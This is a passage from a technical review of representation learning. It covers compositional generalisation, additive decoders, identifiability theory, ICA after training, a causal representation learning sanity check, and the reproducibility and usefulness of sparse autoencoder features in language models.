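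They found two remedies that both encourage the network to draw each coordinate separately before combining them. In the first, every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ gets its own $N$ by $N$ grid of numbers, and a penalty favours grids with a simple structure. The grids came to resemble vertical and horizontal stripes, and the network could place a spot where two stripes crossed.

The second remedy changes the training data. Liang and colleagues added images of single stripes, $N$ vertical and $N$ horizontal, where $N$ is proportional to the image's width. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross in the missing region, but adding some ordinary spots taught it to draw only the intersection. With spots alone, the number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as $N^3$. With stripes included, about $9N$ images were enough ($2N$ stripes and $7N$ spots).

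The stripes are a form of supervision because someone has to make images that show one factor without the other. Such images are easy to make for a spot on a grid, but no photograph shows an object's horizontal position without also showing its vertical position. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their remedies on more realistic images.

### Additive decoders

For some mixing functions, success on unseen combinations is provable. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that draw a separate picture for each block of factors and add the pictures together:

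$$g(z) = \sum_{B} g^{(B)}(z_B).$$

For example, an image of two balls that never overlap on a black background is the sum of separate pictures of each ball. The two blocks are the balls' positions. Equivalently, all mixed second derivatives between blocks are zero, so moving one ball doesn't affect how moving the other changes the image. Tripod penalises the same derivatives.

The theorem needs the following assumptions:

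- Both the true mixing function and the learned decoder are additive, smooth and invertible, and each block's own picture determines the factors in that block.
- The learner has the right number of coordinates, divided into blocks of the right sizes, and reconstructs every training image perfectly.
- It is possible to move between any two training combinations without leaving the set of training combinations.
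- The mixing function is sufficiently nonlinear. If each ball has one factor, its height, the first and second derivatives of both pictures must be four linearly independent vectors at every training combination.

The last condition excludes linear mixing, which stays additive however we mix the factors. The balls' positions don't need to be independent, and the combinations that occur in training can form almost any shape. Under these conditions, the learner recovers each ball's factors as a block, up to the order of the blocks and an invertible transformation within each.

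For every value that a block took in training, whatever the value of the other block, the corresponding part of the learned decoder must match one part of the true mixing function, apart from a constant picture. These constants cancel when we add the parts. The sum of the two learned pictures therefore equals the sum of the two true ones whenever each ball has a value it took in training, so the decoder draws the scene correctly even if those two values never appeared together.

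Lachapelle and colleagues trained decoders on pictures of two balls that moved only up and down and were never both in the upper half. Additive and ordinary decoders both reconstructed the training images well, but the additive ones recovered the balls' heights better, with an average rank correlation between true and learned factors of 0.92 against 0.71. On pictures with both balls in the upper half, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.74. Only the additive decoders could generate such pictures.

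Additivity is a strong restriction. It fails when one ball passes in front of another, because the front ball hides part of the one behind. It also fails for the size and brightness of a single square, because enlarging the square adds more light when the square is brighter. Some of the new combinations may be impossible in reality, such as two solid balls in the same place.

Brady and colleagues therefore expand the set of functions to include products of factors from different blocks, up to a fixed degree. They rely on an earlier theorem that these functions still extend to unseen combinations. Roughly, fixing the degree leaves a finite number of coefficients to determine from the training images. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) also gives a decoder theorem for recombined blocks, which it calls slots.

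### The same restriction is harder to impose on an encoder

The networks studied by Schott and colleagues map images to factors, so a restriction on the decoder helps only if we can transfer it to the inverse function. Brady and colleagues show why this is difficult. An additive decoder has zero mixed second derivatives whatever the data, and we can enforce this through its architecture or with a penalty. Its inverse has no equally simple form. If the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of factors, an encoder that inverts such a decoder can have almost any first derivatives, and any second derivatives, at a given image. A black-and-white 64 by 64 pixel image meets this condition for up to 16 factors.

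There is still a constraint on how the encoder responds to changes that turn one possible image into another. But to impose it for large red squares, we would need to know how images of them can change, and no training image shows that.

We can avoid the problem by learning a decoder and inverting it. A program can search for the code that the decoder turns into a given new image. Alternatively, it can recombine parts of known codes, decode the results, and train the encoder on these artificial images, a method Brady and colleagues call generative replay. In their experiments on photorealistic synthetic images, encoders trained directly from scratch often failed on unseen combinations and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. Search and replay improved performance without additional data.

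An encoder can still succeed without a decoder. Schott and colleagues' supervised networks had no decoder, yet their composition scores on Shapes3D were almost perfect. The theory shows that the necessary bias is hard to specify for an encoder, but a suitable architecture or simple enough images can still produce it.

### Some unseen combinations are harder than others

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) ranks held-out tests by the number of factor values each test combination must share with its closest training combination. For example, a large red square shares two of its three factor values with a large blue square. If training excludes every large red object, every red square and every large square, the closest training combinations share only one value with it.

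By this measure, the composition split of Schott and colleagues is among the easiest. Lowering either of the arm's angles to position 5 turns any test combination into a training combination, so the two differ in only one factor. The split is difficult mainly because training covers so few combinations.

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 supervised models on six data sets. Almost all were accurate on combinations seen in training, and none could handle unseen factor values properly. On new combinations of familiar values, accuracy generally rose with the number of factor values shared with a training combination. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were close to 100% accurate when test combinations shared at least two values with a training combination, but they struggled when the guaranteed minimum was one.

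Their models also did considerably better on MPI3D than those of Schott and colleagues. They couldn't identify the reason, because they had changed the task from regression to classification, the image processing and the networks. The earlier study's very low scores on MPI3D may therefore be due as much to its set-up as to a general weakness of neural networks.

The most successful models had a separate network for each factor. Camposampiero and colleagues then tried a cheaper version, the Attribute Invariant Network, in which each factor has its own first layer and output layer but shares everything in between. The table compares both with an ordinary ResNet-18, giving the percentage of images for which the model predicted every factor correctly when test combinations could share as little as one factor with training:

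| | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra parameters | – | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |
| MPI3D photographs | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (rendered scenes) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| I-RAVEN (visual puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |

Averaged over all six data sets, the Attribute Invariant Network scored about 23 percentage points higher than the ResNet-18. The design requires labels for every factor. Even with those labels and a separate network for each factor, the models got at least one factor wrong in many of the images.

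### More images or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether more training data enables models to generalize to unseen combinations of factor values. They trained ResNet-50 networks to predict two labelled factors, such as an object's shape and colour, and varied the number of values per factor and the number of combinations in which each value appeared.

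When each factor had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, training on four times as many images made little difference. Accuracy remained 60–80% lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones. But the training combinations didn't distinguish the factors. If every circle is red, every square blue and every star green, a network can predict both shape and colour from colour alone, and more images of the same three combinations can't correct this. More images might still help when the combinations distinguish the factors.

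Increasing the share of combinations included in training helped much more. With less than about 10% of them in training, accuracy on the rest was near chance. With 25–75%, accuracy reached 60–80%, and with more than 75%, it exceeded 90% on most data sets. These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best point in each training run.

As the share grew, the representations also became closer to a sum of one vector per factor value:

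$$r(\text{red circle}) \approx u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{circle}}.$$

If a representation is an exact sum of one vector per factor value, a learner can work out unseen combinations by arithmetic. For example, the representation of a blue square is that of a blue circle, minus that of a red circle, plus that of a red square. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are then enough to train a linear classifier that classifies all the others correctly, provided that the vectors are as linearly independent as the sum allows. With ten shapes and ten colours, 20 combinations are enough for the other 80.

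The 20 combinations also have to be connected. Suppose circles and squares appear only in red and blue, while stars and hearts appear only in green and yellow. Each value occurs in two combinations, but a classifier can still tell circles from stars by colour, and may then mistake a green circle for a star.

### Linear and orthogonal representations in pretrained models

Large pretrained models only partly have this additive structure. Uselis and colleagues (2025) estimated the vectors from two combinations per value, using the frozen representations of models such as CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. On every data set, the best model identified at least one factor with over 90% accuracy in unseen combinations, but no model did so for every factor. CLIP was better at colour and DINOv2 at shape.

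Uselis and colleagues found that every pretrained model beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, whereas Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained networks generally did worse. The two studies used different models. Uselis and colleagues also left the pretrained representation unchanged, while Camposampiero and colleagues trained it further on the restricted set of combinations. That further training may have damaged useful structure, but neither study tests this directly.

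Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider factors with two values each, such as red or blue and circle or square, and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on a fixed representation. They require the classifiers to be correct on every combination of values, and to give the same probabilities, whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. They prove that the representation of each combination must then be a sum of vectors, one for each of its factor values, and that the change from red to blue must be at right angles to the change from circle to square.

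Requiring identical probabilities is much stricter than requiring correct classification, and Uselis and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling the requirement an idealisation. A model could classify every new combination correctly without producing identical probabilities, so the word "requires" in their paper's title is accurate only under this strict definition.

They then measured the structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models. A sum of one vector per factor value explained 40–60% of the variance in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between the directions of different factors was about 0.1 (0 means a right angle), compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models with more additive representations also classified unseen combinations more accurately, even when the classifiers were trained on only 10%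 of the combinations. This is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't show that making a representation more additive would improve accuracy.

None of these conditions requires each factor to have its own coordinate, because rotating a representation preserves both the sums and the right angles. Good performance on unseen combinations can therefore show that a model represents the factors consistently, but not that it has recovered each one in its own coordinate.

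## Tests on physical systems, microscopy and language models

The benchmark datasets include the value of every factor, but photographs of cells and the internal states of a language model come without these values. Researchers therefore often check whether training the same model again gives the same representation, which they can do without knowing the factor values.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the true factors

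Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate this question from the question of recovery. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the encoders from any two training runs that reach the lowest possible loss. The representation is statistically identifiable, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if some simple map $h$, such as a rotation, makes the two nearly equal:

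$$\|f - h \circ f'\| \le \varepsilon.$$

It is structurally identifiable if a map of this kind brings every such encoder close to the true factors $u$:

$$\|h \circ f - u\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The norm is the worst error over essentially all observations. If every run is within $\varepsilon$ of the true factors after a rotation, any two runs are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other after a rotation, so structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. The converse is false because runs can all produce the same entangled code.

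Their main theorem is about statistical identifiability. Suppose that every run produces the same outputs, as an autoencoder would if it always found the best reconstruction. Suppose also that the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$. Then the representation is the same in every run up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to

$$\sqrt{2L + L^2}.$$

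The theorem needs almost no assumptions about how the data arose, but the bound loosens quickly as distortion grows. The square root in the bound is 0.14 when the distortion $L$ is 1% and 0.46 when it is 10%. If the images show a square whose sides range from 10 to 40 pixels, moving the largest square changes the image twice as much as moving the smallest. A decoder that drew these images would need $1 + L$ to be at least $\sqrt{2}$, so the square root would be at least 1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the decoder is hard to test in practice.

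Structural identifiability also requires that the true mixing function nearly preserve distances, that the factors be independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstruct its inputs perfectly.

### Independent component analysis after training

The theory leads to a cheap recipe, similar to the one that Ahuja and colleagues applied to supervised networks:

1. Train an ordinary autoencoder, with no penalty on the code beyond weight decay.
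2. Whiten the codes (make their coordinates uncorrelated, with variance one), which leaves a rotation to find.
3. Use linear ICA to find that rotation.

Nelson and colleagues first checked whether these steps make the representations of separately trained models match. For each pair of models, they found the rotation that best aligned the two representations and measured how much it improved on reordering the coordinates alone. Without comparing the two models, ICA achieved 25% of that improvement for two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, 40% for two image classifiers and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. ICA therefore resolves some, but not all, of the ambiguity in real models.

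On images with known factors, they followed the protocol that Hsu and colleagues had used for QLAE, including the use of labels to select models. The table gives the InfoM scores:

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D photographs | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Autoencoder and ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
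| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Adding ICA nearly doubled the score on the three rendered collections and hardly changed it on the real photographs. Nelson and colleagues call their result state of the art, but they did not compare it with QLAE, which had averaged 0.76 on the same four collections. The method's main advantage is that it works on a model somebody else has already trained.

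### Biology and batch effects in cell images

They tried this on OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of stained cells. The images come from experiments in which biologists disable a gene in some of the cells and look for a change in their appearance. Differences between microscopes, laboratories and plates (the trays that hold the cells) also change the images. Biologists call these differences batch effects and can rarely measure all of them.

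Nelson and colleagues trained a classifier to tell cells with a disabled gene from untreated cells. They used 80% of the plates for training and tested on the other 20%, so a classifier that relied on the peculiarities of its training plates would do badly. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random treated example above a random untreated one, and 0.5 is chance. They also measured concentration, which is how much better the most useful quarter of the coordinates predicted the treatment than the remaining coordinates did:

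| Representation | AUROC, averaged over six genes | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.690 | 0.163 |
| Whitened | 0.717 | 0.332 |
| Whitened, then rotated by ICA | 0.733 | 0.386 |
| Whitened, then rotated at random | 0.703 | 0.287 |

ICA gave the best AUROC for every gene, and the random rotation shows that the choice of axes matters. The classifier uses decision trees, so it benefits when useful information lies along single axes. But whitening accounts for well over half of the improvement.

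Nelson and colleagues conclude that ICA disentangled biological variation from batch effects. Their evidence is indirect, because both measurements concern predictions of the treatment. A more direct test would check whether different coordinates predict the plate and the treatment. Even that would not show that any coordinate matches a true biological factor, since nobody has a list of those factors for these cells.

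### An optical apparatus with known settings

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) avoided this problem by using an apparatus whose factors they could set. Light from red, green and blue LEDs passes through two rotating polarisers to a camera, and sensors along the way measure the light, the electric current and the polarisers' positions. The five factors are the three brightness settings and the two polariser angles.

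The mixing function is simple compared with others in the field. Brightness affects most pixels almost linearly, and the polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ plus a small constant. The dimming depends only on the difference between the two angles, but reflections from the polarisers' frames form a halo at the edge of the image that reveals each angle separately.

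Gamella and colleagues tested three methods of causal representation learning, which aims to recover factors that may influence one another. All three are weakly supervised:

- **Contrastive causal representation learning** receives one group of images taken under normal conditions and five more, in each of which the experimenters shifted a different factor.
- **Multiview learning**, the method of Yao and colleagues, receives images together with simultaneous sensor readings that depend on only some of the factors.
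- **CITRIS** receives images in time order and a record of which factor, if any, the experimenters set at each step.

The settings were chosen to satisfy each method's assumptions about the factors, so only the mixing function could violate the theory's assumptions. Every experiment was repeated with a simulator that turned the same settings into noiseless images and readings.

Only the contrastive method did much better on simulated data than on real images, with an MCC of 0.89 versus 0.29. On the real images, the causal relations it inferred also varied widely between random seeds. The 0.89 may overstate how well the method separated the factors, because the factors were correlated, and Joshi and colleagues found that correlation can raise the MCC of an entangled code. Gamella and colleagues attribute the lower score on real images to noise, which makes it harder to detect the shifts in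 the factors that the method relies on. But the simulator also smooths away some of the finer reflections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

The multiview method recovered the three brightness settings from images paired with the light and current readings, even though different settings can give similar readings, which violates the theory's assumptions. It failed on a seemingly easier task, recovering a polariser's angle from images paired with a sensor that reports that angle almost exactly. In a search over training settings, a representation trained to capture brightness predicted the second polariser's angle with an $R^2$ of about 0.6, because the angle was correlated with brightness. Representations trained on that polariser's own sensor typically reached only about 0.4.

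CITRIS failed on both real and simulated images. When a network predicted each factor from the coordinates assigned to it, the average $R^2$ was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones. The original CITRIS experiments used true factor values to choose among models. Gamella and colleagues left out this step because they considered it unrealistic, but the scores they computed during training did not suggest that it would have helped. They could not find the cause of the failure.

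The factors were easy to recover with labels. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the factors of new images with an $R^2$ of 0.98 on the data for the first two methods and 0.91 on the data for CITRIS. The multiview method's image encoder recovered the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993 when trained on labels. The encoder could therefore extract the angles from the images, but training on pairs of views did not lead it to do so.

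A method that fails on a system this simple will probably fail on more complicated ones, although success here would not have guaranteed success elsewhere. Two of the three methods did no better on noiseless simulated images, so the theory's assumptions about real images don't seem to be the main obstacle for them. The cause could be problems with optimisation, architecture or sample size, which identifiability theorems usually assume away.

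### Sparse autoencoders and language models

The factors that generate text might include topic, language, tone and grammar, but nobody has a complete list or a record of their values. Researchers therefore can't measure recovery directly. As substitutes, they measure whether separate runs find the same features and whether those features are useful. Most of them also study the narrower question of which concepts a trained language model uses, by analysing its activations, the vectors it computes while processing text.

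A sparse autoencoder does this without labels. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer vector $z$ and reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, called a feature, that researchers hope corresponds to one concept. The model again assumes linear mixing, but it can have far more features than activation coordinates, and its inductive bias is sparsity instead of independence. *ICA Lens* (2026) instead applies linear ICA to the activations and compares the results with those of published sparse autoencoders. Standard ICA needs no large training run, but it cannot return more components than the activations have coordinates.

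### Do different seeds find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activations from Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only the random seed for the initial weights differed. They then matched the features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

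Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For a larger autoencoder, with about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

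Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs in a larger experiment. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Of all features, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and 10% in at most 5%. They compared only decoder vectors and used a different model and a smaller autoencoder, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

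The way an autoencoder enforces sparsity also affects the result. In the table, stable features are those that reappear in at least 95% of runs, and unstable ones in at most 5%. All four autoencoders use about 60 features at a time:

| How the autoencoder enforces sparsity | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation (ReLU) | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 64 largest activations (TopK) | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
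| The same, with nested limits (HierarchicalTopK) | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most reproducible autoencoder reconstructs the activations worst, so a researcher can make features more reproducible by choosing a stronger bias, even if that bias doesn't suit the model. More data helps only up to a point. For the TopK autoencoder, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens (word fragments). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

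Much of the disagreement resembles the rotation problem from linear ICA. Individual unstable features differ between runs, but together they span similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in generic directions of a 32-dimensional space and another 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe the same plane. The autoencoders therefore recovered the plane as a block but not the features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that other mechanisms may also produce unstable features in real models.

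Removing the unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for how rarely they were active. As a control, they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic explanations of the features could still score highly on the random model, so a plausible description of a feature is weaker evidence than its reappearance.

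### Tests with known features and random baselines

A feature's reappearance doesn't show that it is correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested correctness by generating artificial activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the right number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers observe in real models, three types recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The autoencoders mainly recovered the most common features, which help most with reconstruction. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while another type recovered three of the 3,200.

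On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines in which they froze the encoder or decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to its random values. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting labelled concepts from small sets of features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at targeted edits to what the model recalls. Good scores on these usual tests of usefulness can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, because largely random features score about as well.

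### Comparison with supervised probes

Linear probes can also detect concepts in a language model's activations, but each probe needs labels for its concept, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on an autoencoder's features, on 113 yes-or-no tasks. For the autoencoder probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on those. Because both kinds of probe use labels, the experiment tests whether features learned without labels are a better starting point than raw activations.

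For a fair comparison, the study simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plentiful data from Gemma-2-9B, this practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new examples would have fallen slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no advantage on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the tasks.

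The win rate rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use every word of the text and the ordinary probes only the last word. It fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use the whole text too. More recently, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared linear, attention-based and autoencoder probes and reached the conclusion in its title, which weakens the argument that probes need too many labels.

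An autoencoder feature for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. In French translation, the AUROC was only 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the phrase at all. This suggests that a feature can match its description without capturing the concept. Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences. On examples that the data set had apparently mislabelled, it was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the data set's labels.

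Artificial activations let researchers test both approaches against known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies like "dog" and "animal". Supervised probes detected features with an average F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of occurrences detected, and 1 is perfect). The best autoencoder reached about 0.88, but that score covers only the features it found, and its 4,096 coordinates were too few to give most of the 16,384 features one of their own. The probes needed labels for every feature they detected, and in a real language model nobody can label concepts that nobody has thought of.
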